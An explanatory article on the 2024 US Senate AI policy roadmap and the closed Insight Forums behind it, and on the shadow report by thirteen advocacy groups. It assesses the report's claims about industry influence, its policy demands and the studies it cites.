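# "Put the Public in the Driver's Seat": the 2024 shadow report on the Senate AI roadmap

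## The Senate's AI forums, the roadmap and the dispute over who shaped them

On 15 May 2024, four United States senators published *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, a 31-page policy document that they called a roadmap for the Senate. Five days later, thirteen advocacy and research groups, including the AI Now Institute and Friends of the Earth, responded with *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024). They called it a shadow report, the usual term for an unofficial report that outsiders write in response to an official one. The groups objected to the roadmap's contents and to the series of closed meetings that produced it, which they argued the technology industry had steered.

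The four senators in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group were Chuck Schumer of New York, then the Democratic majority leader; Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico; and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. Schumer's role mattered most because the majority leader largely decides which bills reach the Senate floor and when.

A bill normally starts in a committee, which holds public hearings, amends the text and sends it to the full Senate. In June 2023 Schumer announced the SAFE Innovation Framework, a set of policy aims for AI, and said that committee hearings alone would not be enough. He promised a series of "AI Insight Forums" instead. Gabby Miller (2023) tracked the forums for the news site Tech Policy Press in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, and much of what outsiders know about them comes from her interviews with people who attended.

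### How the forums ran

Nine forums took place between 13 September and 6 December 2023, after three briefings for senators over the summer. The first covered AI as a whole. The others covered innovation, the workforce, "high impact" uses (such as lending, housing and criminal justice), elections, privacy and liability, transparency and copyright, long-term risk, and national security. The hosts invited all other senators but excluded the press and the public.

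More than sixty-five senators came to the first forum, where the rules barred them from asking questions. Attendance then fell. Miller lists only two senators besides the hosts at the eighth forum, which was on what Schumer's office called "doomsday scenarios". The meetings also got shorter. The first was scheduled for about six hours and the second for three. The fourth gave sixteen experts two hours in total, or seven and a half minutes each if no senator spoke. Some of the experts told Miller they had felt rushed.

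### The roadmap and the senators' case for it

The roadmap came out on Wednesday, 15 May 2024, five months after the last forum. The shadow report's timeline gives 14 May, but Miller, Lennett and Hendrix (2024) confirm the 15th in *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*. In the roadmap, the working group usually "encourages the relevant committees" to consider or explore something. The document is not a bill, and it does not bind companies, federal agencies or even those committees. Schumer said that month that the Senate would not wait for one comprehensive plan, and that separate committees would turn the roadmap into legislation.

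The roadmap has eight parts. On innovation, the senators wanted non-defence federal spending on AI to reach at least $32 billion a year. On the workforce, they favoured retraining, better statistics on automation and changes to immigration law for highly skilled technical workers. On high impact uses, they held that existing consumer and civil rights law should apply to AI, and asked committees to look for gaps. The short part on elections is mostly about watermarks and other ways to show where content came from. On privacy and liability, they backed a comprehensive federal privacy law and asked whether the rules on liability for harm from AI need clarifying. The part on transparency and copyright deals with disclosure, training data and unauthorised copies of people's voices and likenesses. On AI risk, they suggested that committees consider rules based on a system's capabilities. The last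 part, on national security, covers topics from military recruitment to export controls.

The senators had reasons for working this way. AI spans the jurisdictions of several committees. A lending algorithm, a diagnostic tool and an autonomous weapon would go to three different committees, and none would see the whole subject. The working group wrote that it meant to "complement the traditional congressional committee-driven policy process", and it left drafting legislation to the committees.

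Closing the final session, Schumer said that senators had "learned a great deal about AI" (Fortune, 2023). Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, told reporters that she had expected the first forum to be a "nothingburger" but had found it extremely helpful.

Another reason for the format was candour. The roadmap describes an "unvarnished discussion" among people who seldom meet, with the experts free to challenge one another. The senators did not explain why that required a closed door, but the usual reasoning is that people concede more when they are not performing for cameras. Miller's account gives this some support, since the format of the fourth forum let participants speak more freely than they could have at a hearing.

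Finally, no AI law could pass without support from both parties, because Democrats held the Senate narrowly and Republicans held the House. So the roadmap keeps to what the senators who wrote it took to be areas of consensus. Young said in November that he had heard less disagreement about the role of government than he had expected.

The argument from lawmakers' ignorance is probably the weakest of these. The German Marshall Fund, in *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum*, welcomed their humility but disputed that they were "starting from scratch", given how much Congress, the White House and federal agencies had already done on AI. *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* made the same point more forcefully, arguing that the evidence for legislation was already plain before the first forum met.

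### The charge that industry steered the process

The thirteen groups called the forums an "industry-driven process" that had led, unsurprisingly, to an industry-friendly result. They noted that none of the nine forums was public and that, by their figure, 41% of the participants had ties to the technology industry. They also cited the $64,154,433 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent on federal lobbying in 2023. For Schumer's own ties to the sector, they drew on a report by the campaign group Fight for the Future and the Revolving Door Project, which said he had taken more than $780,000 in campaign contributions from it, and on the *New York Post*, which had found more than eighty of his former staff who used that experience to get prestigious jobs, some at large technology companies. They added that more than a year after Schumer first promised urgent action, he had brought no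 AI bill to the floor.

Some senators were unhappy too. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, said on the eve of the first forum that "tech billionaires want to lobby Congress behind closed doors", and afterwards she called the closed sessions a "terrible precedent" for making law. Several others worried that the forums would achieve nothing. Lummis, a Republican, had also expected little, but the meeting changed her mind.

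The sharpest complaint concerned Clearview AI, a company that collects photographs of faces from the internet without consent and sells facial recognition to police. Its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, attended the fourth forum. Fight for the Future (2023) called the invitation astounding and said that Schumer had at first left civil rights groups out of his AI discussions. Biometric Update reported that Ton-That compared AI to the typewriter and the automobile, which people had also feared, and cited his product's use in Ukraine and in freeing wrongly convicted prisoners. Several people in the room told Miller that Ton-That got a notable amount of speaking time.

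### What the participant lists show

Much of this can be checked against the roadmap's appendix, which names everyone who took part. The groups are right about secrecy, with one qualification. They wrote that what the public knew of the forums came from Miller's tracker and from civil society participants, but Schumer's office also posted written statements from participants, for instance in *Statements From The Ninth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. The appendix links to such statements only from the second forum onwards, so the public record is thinnest for the first forum, which drew the most famous executives and by far the most senators.

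That first forum is also where the charge of imbalance is strongest. The appendix lists 31 people:

| Affiliation | People | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| Technology companies | 16 | Microsoft (3, counting its former chief executive Bill Gates), Google (2), Meta (2), Palantir (2), Tesla and X (2), Anthropic, Hugging Face, IBM, NVIDIA, OpenAI |
| Trade associations | 3 | Motion Picture Association (2), Aerospace Industries Association |
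| Special Competitive Studies Project | 2 | Its chair, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and its own chief executive |
| Labour unions | 3 | AFL-CIO, American Federation of Teachers, Writers Guild |
| Civil rights organisations | 3 | UnidosUS (2), Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights |
| Technology ethics groups and researchers | 4 | Center for Humane Technology (2), Humane Intelligence, Deborah Raji of UC Berkeley and Mozilla |

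Technology companies therefore had just over half of the 31 names, or 19 (61%) with the trade associations included. Miller counted only 22 participants at this forum. The difference is almost certainly due to colleagues who attended together. Nine organisations appear twice on the longer list, and counting each once, with Gates separate, gives exactly 22. Eleven of those 22 came from technology companies, so their share is about half on either count. The presence of the three civil rights representatives is hard to reconcile with Fight for the Future's remark about exclusion, unless the group meant earlier conversations or a first draft of the guest list.

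Later forums had more varied participants. Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University professor who took part in the fourth, told Miller that she had been unhappy with the balance of the first and was glad of the wider range of voices since. Schumer called balanced and diverse views "a top priority" at the third forum, in *Senator Schumer Opening Remarks* (2023), and five of the fifteen participants there were union representatives. Miller thought the ninth forum was perhaps the least balanced of all. Its 21 participants included two civil liberties groups and one union, and most of the rest came from technology, defence and national security.

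The shadow report says 41% of participants across all nine forums came from industry, and links to Miller's tracker. Miller's own tally, made after six forums, was 44 people from industry out of 108, which is 41%, so the groups very probably applied a six-forum figure to all nine. Their timeline also starts the forums on 21 September, which is actually the day the tracker first appeared. Using the six-forum figure makes little difference. The last three forums had 57 participants, about 20 of them from technology companies or technology investors, which brings the share for the whole series to about 39%. Counting film, music, news and defence businesses as well puts it a few points above 41%. It is also unclear who counts as industry, since Miller's four "tech industry leaders" at the workforce forum must include Mastercard's head of personnel.

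At 40%, industry was the largest single bloc but still a minority, and that figure alone doesn't establish whether its share was too large. Industry had some advantage in repeat invitations. The five people who appear at two forums each are Schmidt, the chief executives of his organisation and Palantir, the head of the Aerospace Industries Association and one union official, Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO.

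A count of the shadow report's own contributors supports its case better. Only one of the thirteen groups took part in any forum. This was Color of Change, a racial justice organisation whose president, Rashad Robinson, attended the sixth forum, on privacy and liability. None of the organisations that signed the report in support appears in the appendix either. Civil society as a whole was still well represented, through groups such as the NAACP, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Public Knowledge and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The appendix does not show whether the senators passed over the absent groups or whether some of them declined.

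The money is weaker evidence than it looks. The $64 million covers federal lobbying on every subject, including tax, antitrust and government contracts, and the groups did not separate out the part that concerned AI, let alone the forums. Amazon is one of the four companies in the total, but nobody from Amazon appears on any of the nine lists. The groups also wrote that a "significant proportion of these funds" had gone to Schumer, but campaign contributions are separate from lobbying budgets, and the $780,000 would in any case be about 1% of the lobbying total. The contributions are a fair reason to watch Schumer closely, but they are not evidence about what happened in the forums.

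It is harder to judge how much the forums delayed legislation. Schumer said in May 2023 that there was no time for waste or delay, and a year later he had a roadmap but no floor vote. Committees kept working throughout, though. A Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on AI legislation the day before the first forum, and in October the four hosts introduced an AI bill of their own. The groups compared the delay with 2022, when Schumer did not bring technology antitrust bills to a vote although, by their account, a supermajority of lawmakers supported them. The comparison is some evidence of Schumer's priorities, but it also suggests that he could hold up a bill without nine forums.

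In the shadow report, the groups made a checkable claim that the "high impact" forum had no critics of law enforcement technology and that the national security forum had no critics of the technology used to police migrants.

*Statement of Patrick Toomey* (2023), which Toomey submitted to the national security forum for the ACLU, criticises the Automated Targeting System. The Department of Homeland Security uses this system to score travellers and applicants for immigration benefits by secret rules, and Toomey wrote that the scores can lead to long detentions at the border and unexplained visa denials. He added that nobody outside the government has evidence that the system is reliable, and that it may draw on watchlists that disproportionately name Muslims. In *AI Insight Forum* (2023), submitted to the same forum for the Brennan Center for Justice, Faiza Patel cited the government's own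 findings against screening people through their social media. A 2016 brief from the department concluded that the practice had turned up no clear links to national security concerns among refugees, and intelligence officials who vetted visa applicants this way concluded that it added "no value".

The first half is closer to the truth but still overstated. Yvette Badu-Nimako (2023), writing for the National Urban League in *AI Insight Forum*, said that over-surveillance of Black communities had led to improper arrests, excessive force and death, and asked the Justice Department to make sure that police technology serves equitable public safety. These points take up a few sentences in a statement mainly about jobs, health and schools. Surya Mattu (2023), in *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum on Innovation*, wrote one line about algorithms that decide who goes to prison. Miller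 reports that a labour leader at the forum answered Ton-That by pointing out that facial recognition had also been used to surveil workers and unmask protesters. The forum therefore included critics of police technology, but none of them submitted a statement mainly about it, while a vendor of such technology had plenty of time to talk.

"Put the Public in the Driver's Seat" acknowledges that academics, unions and civil society groups were included, but says the process "marginalized" their interests. The roadmap's official summary of the national security forum supports this complaint and offered a stronger argument than the one the report made. The summary records agreement on staying ahead of adversaries, on robust investment and on giving the Defense Department access to AI. Matthew Biggs, president of a union of federal engineers, had warned the forum against spending billions of dollars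 on something so uncertain without strict oversight. The summary omits his warning and everything Toomey and Patel wrote about surveillance, borders and civil liberties.

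## What the shadow report says and asks for

The shadow report opens with a list of 53 names. Thirteen are the groups that wrote it, 22 are organisations that signed in support, and 18 are individuals, most of them academics. EPIC (2024), the Electronic Privacy Information Center and one of the thirteen, gives the same total. But a privacy centre at Georgetown's law school appears twice under slightly different names, so the real number is 52. The contributors range from the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, to Just Futures Law, which works on immigrants' rights. No trade union wrote or signed the report, although it has a chapter on labour.

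Four of the authors told Hendrix (2024), in *Reading the "Shadow Report" on US AI Policy*, that they assembled the report in a shared Google document in the days after the roadmap came out and then invited others to sign. Much of the content was older. Cynthia Conti-Cook of the Surveillance Resistance Lab called it an accumulation of conversations that some of them had been having for ten years. Nasser Eledroos of Color of Change said the groups had realised during the forums that the result would fall short and that they should be ready to counter it. They were therefore objecting partly to a document they had not yet seen, which helps to explain why so little of the report is about the roadmap's text.

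### An earlier shadow report

AI Now had published a shadow report before, Richardson's *Confronting Black Boxes* (2019), which was a coalition's response to the New York City government. In August 2017 a council member, James Vacca, introduced a bill that would have made city agencies publish the source code of the algorithms they used to police, penalise or serve residents. By December the council had replaced that requirement with a task force. It had eighteen months to recommend, among other things, how residents could get an explanation of an automated decision and how the city could check for disparate impact. A practice has a disparate impact if it is neutral on its face but harms one protected group more than others. The mayor released the task force's findings in November 2019. According to MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps*, the task force concluded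 that there were no quick answers, even about what counts as an automated decision system.

AI Now and its partners published their own account two weeks later. They had written it in anticipation of the official report, so they did not formally review that report either, but Richardson and the other contributors did much of what a review would have done. They gave a dated history of the task force and made recommendations on each provision of the law that had created it. They added recommendations for particular city agencies and gave reasons for most of their proposals so that other cities could adapt them. They also had inside information, because Meredith Whittaker of AI Now had sat on the task force. The 2024 groups also included a timeline and declined to review the official document, but they had days instead of two years and produced much less that a legislator could copy into a bill.

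### The argument and the "Mountains of Evidence"

The shadow report's central argument is that Congress should pass AI laws that regulators and courts can enforce. AI already influences decisions in schools, workplaces, housing, banking and the courts, and companies' promises have not stopped the resulting harms. The report argues that Congress doesn't need another round of fact-finding, because researchers, journalists and community groups have documented these harms for years, in many cases since before ChatGPT. "It's not time for another framework," Sarah Myers West of AI Now told Hendrix. In AI Now's statement on the roadmap, Kak and Myers West, the institute's two directors, wrote that a long list of proposals was no substitute for enforceable law and that companies "certainly know the difference".

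The groups called it "futile" to engage with a roadmap produced by such a process, and instead offered what they described as an alternative vision. Each of the report's eleven chapters has an argument, usually about a page long, followed by a table headed "Mountains of Evidence" that lists publications with their authors and years.

Friends of the Earth and the other groups put the number of sources at 206. The tables have 207 rows, but three works recur, leaving 203 separate works. Veena Dubal's article on algorithmic wage discrimination, for instance, appears twice under labour and once under competition. Racial justice has the longest table, with 38 entries, and climate the shortest, with nine.

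The entries include peer-reviewed papers, books, news stories, campaign fact sheets and a lawsuit, with no notes on what each one found or how strong it is. Some contributors cited their own work. Just Futures Law, for example, is a named author of 11 of the 28 entries on immigration. Those entries may still be right, and some report on government records that would otherwise not be public, but a Senate aide who wanted independent confirmation would have to look for it.

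The groups also overstated what the list shows when they wrote that it "universally points to the need for enforceable regulatory proposals". The list includes *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, for example, which proposes that developers document their own models.

A larger gap in the argument is that proof that a system does harm is a reason to act but doesn't settle which law to pass. A false match by facial recognition could justify a ban, an accuracy standard, a limit on when police may rely on a match, or a right to damages. A few of the listed works do discuss legal mechanisms, including one by EPIC and Consumer Reports on how the Federal Trade Commission could require data minimization under its existing powers. The report's chapters vary a good deal in how specific they are about such mechanisms.

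### Demands that Congress could draft

The labour chapter has the clearest demand of the nine chapters outside competition and industrial policy. The groups argued that employers use opaque software to hire, monitor and dismiss people, and that workers with disabilities suffer most. In their example, a monitoring tool could flag the extra breaks a worker needs to check their blood sugar, and the employer could then discipline the worker. State privacy laws give people some control over their data as consumers but do little for them at work. So the groups asked for three federal rights for workers: to know how an employer uses AI, to see the data it collects, and to use that data collectively in organising and bargaining. This is specific enough to draft into law, though a drafter would still have to decide whether contractors are covered. The groups also made the broader claim that workers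 should have "a determining role" in how employers introduce AI, but they proposed no mechanism for it, such as a veto or a duty to bargain.

In the privacy chapter, the groups warned that the race to build larger models rewards companies for gathering ever more personal data. Their example was ChatGPT, which sometimes disclosed personal information in reply to users' prompts. They wanted binding data minimization, meaning that a company could collect and keep only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. The rule would cover data a company gathers from its own users and limit the reuse of data to train AI. The groups also wrote that emotion analysis and predictive policing "simply lack scientific validity", but they did not ask for a ban on either, although the table lists a campaign by the digital rights group Access Now to ban biometric surveillance.

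On climate, the groups argued that large-scale AI increases carbon emissions and helps spread climate disinformation. They pointed to coal plants staying open longer to meet demand for power, and cited a forecast that data centres' energy use would double within two years. They asked Congress to make technology companies publish annual reports on the environmental impact of their models and hardware, including energy use, electronic waste and pollution. This request could go into a bill almost as written, except for one phrase. Companies would have to publish the reports "before advertising their AI tools as allies in the fight against climate change", so read literally, a company that never advertised in this way would not have to publish any.

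The same chapter recommends data minimization as a way to limit large-scale AI. This seems a poor fit, because a rule about personal data restricts only one input to a model, and a company could comply and still build a bigger data centre.

The poverty chapter has the fullest set of demands. It covers benefits, housing, low-wage work, child welfare and schools. One of its examples is Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Millions of people have lost Medicaid coverage for "procedural reasons", which the groups connected to states' automated eligibility systems. The groups asked Congress to forbid certain high-risk uses of AI. For the rest, they wanted testing, monitoring, government oversight, ways for people to get wrong decisions corrected, and power for affected communities to slow or stop a system. Users of AI would also have to keep a way of doing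 the same job without it. That last duty is precise enough to enforce, but the ban is not, because the groups never named the uses they would forbid. The chapter also calls the results of AI in poor people's lives "universally devastating", a claim too broad for twelve sources to establish.

Two more chapters contain a real legal demand but leave out an essential part of it. On immigration, the groups warned that the Department of Homeland Security was using AI in decisions about whom to detain, deport or naturalise, and that automation could amplify existing biases and hide them. They said the tools already in use included facial recognition and electronic monitoring. They want AI in policing and enforcement suspended until it meets "essential safeguards for impacted communities". A suspension is easy to write into law, but the condition for lifting it is harder because the chapter doesn't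 list the safeguards. Paromita Shah, the director of Just Futures Law, came closer to a workable test when she told Hendrix that a record of violations should be grounds for suspending a product.

The accountability chapter would reverse the burden of proof, so that vendors and public authorities would have to show why a system is beneficial before anyone deploys it. The groups feared that audits would otherwise shrink to a technical checklist, citing auditors who are formally independent but need a good reputation with the industry to get work. They wanted evaluations to cover social effects as well, and members of the public to have the means to contest or reject a system. The chapter does not specify who would judge the benefit or by what standard. The Kak and Myers West statement has a narrower version, in which companies would have to demonstrate that a product is safe before release.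 The two tests could give different results for a safe but useless chatbot, or for a useful but risky medical tool.

### Chapters that state only an aim

The racial justice chapter has the most evidence, but its demands are among the vaguest. The groups argued that algorithms in policing, lending and hiring entrench discrimination, and that opaque systems make disparate impact harder to prove. They cited the case of a 25-year-old Detroit man whom police arrested for felony theft after a facial recognition tool misidentified him. They called for "regulatory mechanisms backed by robust enforcement bodies" and for breaking up the technology giants, but neither demand specifies a rule that would have prevented the arrest.

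In the chapter on consumers, the groups allege that companies release generative AI without independent checks and then disclaim responsibility for what it does. Snapchat, for instance, warned on its information page that its AI feature could produce harmful or misleading content and told users to verify any advice themselves. The chapter ends with "This is not enough." It opens by noting that consumer protection law already applies to all AI systems, so the groups may be implicitly asking for enforcement more than a new statute.

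The democracy chapter treats election deepfakes as a smaller danger than private vendors taking over public functions and keeping how they work secret. It links to reporting on New York City's MyCity chatbot, which gave the public false information. Conti-Cook told Hendrix that the chatbot's answers had suggested bosses could take their workers' tips, and that the city's own report on its algorithms listed the training data as proprietary. The chapter doesn't propose any remedy, including the obvious one of barring agencies from buying systems whose data they cannot disclose.

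Some contributors were more specific elsewhere. The Economic Security Project's press release on the day of publication, *New Shadow Report Addresses Gaps in the Senate Roadmap for AI* (2024), called for more resources for enforcement agencies and more technical expertise in government.

The chapters, written quickly by many authors, do not always agree. The racial justice chapter states that "we cannot reform AI" because such systems cannot tell whom to protect from whom to prosecute. If that is right, testing would be pointless in policing, and a temporary suspension would be too weak. Yet the groups asked for testing and audits in the chapters on accountability and poverty, and for a temporary suspension in the chapter on immigration. Their racial justice table even lists a technical paper called *Certifying and removing disparate impact*.

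These positions can be reconciled if testing serves mainly to expose systems that agencies should then reject. That reading fits the accountability chapter, which insists on the public's power to refuse. But a senator could fairly ask whether the groups wanted better AI in policing or none, because the text supports both answers. Eledroos was milder in the interview, saying that racial justice and innovation "can occur concurrently".

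### Two of the cited studies

The shadow report relies heavily on its sources, so it matters whether they support the claims they are cited for. Two citations in the racial justice chapter are worth checking.

The first concerns biased advice. The groups wrote that, in the criminal justice system, an online experiment had shown AI recommendations introducing racial and religious bias into previously unbiased decisions. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports the experiment, which was about mental health crises. In it, 438 clinicians and 516 other people each read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline about a man in distress, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The researchers randomly varied whether the man was Black or white, and whether the summary identified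 him as Muslim.

Participants who had no AI advice showed no significant bias. Others got advice from a language model that the researchers had deliberately biased by training it further on 2,000 short sentences. When this model told people what to do, the odds that a clinician would call the police were 1.54 times as high for a Black man as for a white man, and 1.49 times as high for a Muslim man as for one whose religion the summary didn't mention. For non-experts, the figures were 1.55 and 1.72. These gaps did not appear when an unbiased model gave the same kind of instruction, or when the biased model only flagged a risk of violence and left the response to the participant.

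So the study supports a narrower claim, that instructions from a biased model can make people's decisions biased. It doesn't show that AI advice in general has this effect, and it wasn't about criminal justice. The participants also may not have been "previously unbiased". As Adam and colleagues acknowledged, the summaries stated race and religion openly, which may not trigger the prejudice that a name or an accent would.

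The groups also left out the result most useful to a lawmaker, which is that a change of wording removed the disparity. The drawback of this remedy is that the biased flags had no measurable influence on anyone's decisions, so they were harmless largely because people ignored them.

The mortgage example is weaker. The groups wrote that lenders' use of AI denies "fair rates" to Black and Hispanic borrowers, and presented this as an established finding. They linked to an investigation by the news site The Markup and to a *Forbes* article about it. The reporters took about 2.4 million applications from 2019 for conventional home loans, the kind the government does not insure, and compared applicants who were alike in income, debt, loan size and other recorded characteristics (Martinez, 2021, *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data*). The odds of being turned down were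 1.8 times as high for Black applicants as for similar white ones, and 1.4 times as high for Latino applicants. Ratios of odds somewhat exaggerate the difference in likelihood. In the data, 61% of Black applicants for conventional loans got one, but the *Forbes* headline claimed that AI bias had caused the denial of 80% of Black applicants.

The investigation was about denials, so it could not show anything about interest rates, if that is what the groups meant by "rates". It also could not isolate AI's role, because the public data leave out credit scores and the decisions of automated underwriting systems, which recommend whether to approve a loan but can be overridden by lenders. Martinez told Marketplace (2021) that biased algorithms were one crucial driver of the disparities, alongside a human element. The best support for the sentence is therefore the reporter's interpretation rather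 than a measurement.

Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), economists in the Federal Reserve system, had the missing data. Their paper, *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, used confidential records from 2018 and 2019 that included credit scores and the automated recommendations. Lenders turned down about 18% of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for white applicants. After the economists accounted for credit scores, debt and other risk factors, the unexplained gap was 2 percentage points for Black applicants and about 1 point for Hispanic applicants. They found signs that risk factors not in their data explained part of that gap. The unexplained differences in interest rates were one or two hundredths of a percentage point, or a dollar or two a month on a $200,000 loan. The paper came out two months before the shadow report, so the groups could have taken account of it.

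The study does not clear the algorithms entirely. Bhutta and colleagues tested whether lenders treat equally risky applicants differently because of race. They set aside disparate impact, the kind of discrimination that most worried the groups. The automated systems may not use race, but they still approved fewer Black and Hispanic applicants, who on average had lower credit scores and more debt. The economists noted that discrimination elsewhere, such as in the labour market, probably accounts for some of those differences. The groups could have defended the claim that race-blind software passes earlier disadvantages on to the next generation of borrowers.

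An experiment described in Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending* is closer to what they wrote. Donald Bowen and three colleagues altered the applicant's race and credit score on real loan applications and gave them to language models. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. The experiment did not test a lender's working system, and the researchers also found that the disparities could be eliminated.

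## Where the shadow report and the roadmap disagree

The senators and the thirteen groups both recognized that racial discrimination in mortgage lending was already illegal, whether a loan officer or a computer program made the decision. They disagreed about whether existing law is enough, who should benefit from public spending on AI, and which dangers Congress should deal with first. Some of the groups' claims about what the roadmap contains are also wrong.

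### Existing law or new duties

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group wrote that consumer protection and civil rights laws "need to consistently and effectively apply" to AI and to the people who build and use it. A committee that found a gap in those laws could draft language giving regulators the information they need for enforcement. If necessary, it could also add requirements, such as testing, for high-risk uses case by case. The senators added that an opaque automated system "may be unacceptable" where the law requires a clear understanding of how the system works.

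That last remark is stricter than it looks. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who worries mainly about extreme risks, took it to mean that a company could not use a system that can't be explained. Writing as thezvi in *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)*, he thought that such passages should worry AI companies far more than proposed laws on the most advanced models.

The senators were much more hesitant about discrimination itself. They acknowledged that "some have concerns about the potential for disparate impact", and asked committees to explore how AI may affect parts of the population differently, "both positively and negatively". A legal summary, Open Legal Blog Archive's *Bipartisan Senate AI Roadmap Released* (2024), found no specific recommendations on bias, even for facial recognition or employment decisions. The closest the roadmap comes is a request for legislation to ensure that financial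 firms use accurate and representative data in their models.

The groups quoted a word count by Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, who found 28 uses of "innovation" in the roadmap and three of "bias", two of them in the appendix. The main text does contain "bias" only once, but it contains "innovation" only 14 times, and six of those are in headings or in the names of bills, offices and programmes. Excluding those six leaves a ratio of eight to one, which is still lopsided. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) includes a fuller statement in which Overton makes a better point. Overton wrote that the weak language on bias signals to industry that senators think deepfake ads against sitting politicians are a greater threat than software that may deny millions of people fair access to jobs, housing and loans.

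Cody Venzke of the ACLU objected to the same "some have concerns" sentence, given the amount of evidence presented at the forums. One example was tenant-screening software that attaches a criminal or eviction record to the wrong person because two names are similar. Venzke wanted the law to require notice, audits, a human alternative, and the withdrawal of any system whose harms its users cannot reduce. These requirements are more precise than most of what the shadow report asks for.

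The tenant example also shows why existing law might not be enough. A rejected applicant may never learn that the landlord used software, let alone that it relied on a stranger's record, so a right to sue is of little use to them. Disparate impact is also hard to prove, as Friends of the Earth and the other groups stressed. Duties to notify people and to test a system in advance don't depend on the victim finding out first.

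Several think tanks and trade groups thought the senators had this about right. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in later testimony to a House committee that AI is already covered by existing laws, including those on deceptive practices, civil rights, product recalls and defective products. In *Senate AI Working Group’s Roadmap Leaves Many Questions Unanswered*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute endorsed Thierer's observation that the senators had largely avoided a broad AI regulator, compulsory licences and compulsory audits. Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, was also glad to see no "one-size-fits-all federal agency". Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation cited the European Union as a warning, because it had adopted strict rules and now worried about catching up with the American economy. Omaar accepted that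 some problems may need new regulation but thought guidelines and incentives could deal with many others.

This is a reasonable case against a single law for all AI, but it doesn't quite address the position of the groups, who never asked for a single AI regulator. But their demand that vendors show a system's benefit before anyone deploys it is close to licensing. So the disagreement is largely about whether a company should have to justify a system in advance or answer for it only after it has done harm.

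An audit could help settle this disagreement. Regulators could send matched applications to the hiring and tenant-screening systems already in use, identify those that discriminate, and check how many of them had led to a complaint or a penalty. Thierer would have the better argument if most had, but if hardly any had, existing law would be failing where the groups said it fails. Neither document includes such figures.

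### Public money and market power

Most of the early discussion of the roadmap was about its $32 billion, according to the newsletter Transformer. The figure comes from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an earlier advisory body. The senators wanted annual non-defence AI spending to reach that level "as soon as possible", with emergency funding to fill the gap until then. The money would pay for basic research, chip design, prize competitions, AI testing and better government computers, among other things. But the senators did not say how much each should get, and Mowshowitz noted that most of the money could go to semiconductors.

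The usual argument for such spending is that companies underinvest in things that benefit everyone. Mowshowitz, who was sceptical of much of the list, accepted this argument for safety work. It also applies to the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a programme to give researchers publicly funded computing power and data. The senators wanted Congress to put NAIRR into law and fund it.

Free-market critics doubted that AI needed the money. Reason's *Senate's AI Roadmap Released* cited a Goldman Sachs projection that private spending on AI could reach $200 billion by 2025. The *Wall Street Journal* editorial board called the plan a pork barrel and asked why Washington needed to subsidise a technology that Schumer thought was changing too quickly to regulate. In *The Good, The Bad, and the Unanswered in Sen. Schumer’s AI Roadmap*, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance preferred tax relief for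 private research but saw some value in spending on the government's own systems.

The thirteen groups worried instead about where the money would end up. In their chapter on competition, they described AI as a stack of layers, with chips at the bottom, then the cloud data centres that rent out computing power, then large general-purpose models, and finally the applications people use. Most AI companies are in the top layer, and their numbers can grow without threatening the two or three giants that, by the groups' account, dominate the technologies underneath. OpenAI and Anthropic looked able to challenge those giants, but the groups thought "partnerships" with the giants were absorbing or neutralising both companies. The chapter doesn't establish this, since a company can take a giant's money and still compete with it.

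The groups proposed interoperability and data portability, which would let customers switch to a rival without losing their data or rebuilding their software. They also proposed a non-discrimination rule to stop the owner of an essential platform from giving some businesses worse terms than others or favouring its own products. A more drastic proposal was for Congress to treat cloud computing as essential infrastructure and separate its ownership from control of AI, so that a company could own the data centres or control the models that run in them, but not both. The groups also wanted stricter control of mergers and the unwinding of existing partnerships. Regulators could attempt some of this under existing competition law, which the groups wanted enforced in full, but a general separation of cloud and AI would probably need a new statute.

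The senators wrote almost nothing about this. They asked committees to address the difficulties startups face, and supported a study of how federal laws and regulations affect the ability of companies of all sizes to compete. That study would look for obstacles created by government, not by dominant firms. Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute complained that the senators never mentioned market concentration in AI, and she was right about the main text. The only industry whose consolidation they mentioned was journalism.

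This omission also affects who benefits from the spending. If a university spends a grant for computing power on a tech giant's cloud service, the money helps the giant as well as the researchers. Barry Lynn, director of the Open Markets Institute, wrote in its *Senator Schumer's New AI Roadmap Falls Short* that there was no guarantee the money wouldn't go to the same corporations, though he thought "smart public investment" could create alternatives to them.

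In the shadow report's chapter on industrial policy, meaning public spending and rules to steer what an industry builds, the groups wanted a clear mandate that public money should produce public benefit, and wanted that money to support more than large-scale generative AI. They would give priority to tools for checking companies' claims and judge research proposals by their social and climate effects instead of narrow measures of performance.

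Eledroos and Myers West did not reject the Senate's programmes outright. When Hendrix suggested that the shadow report was fairly close to the senators on NAIRR and the CHIPS Act, which subsidises US chip manufacturing, Eledroos agreed that there was "a lot more alignment there". Better laws alongside the spending could satisfy her. Myers West was more doubtful. She wanted a convincing reason to fund AI at all, since she thought its main uses so far were surveillance and the automation of austerity, and meeting her objection might require cutting the budget.

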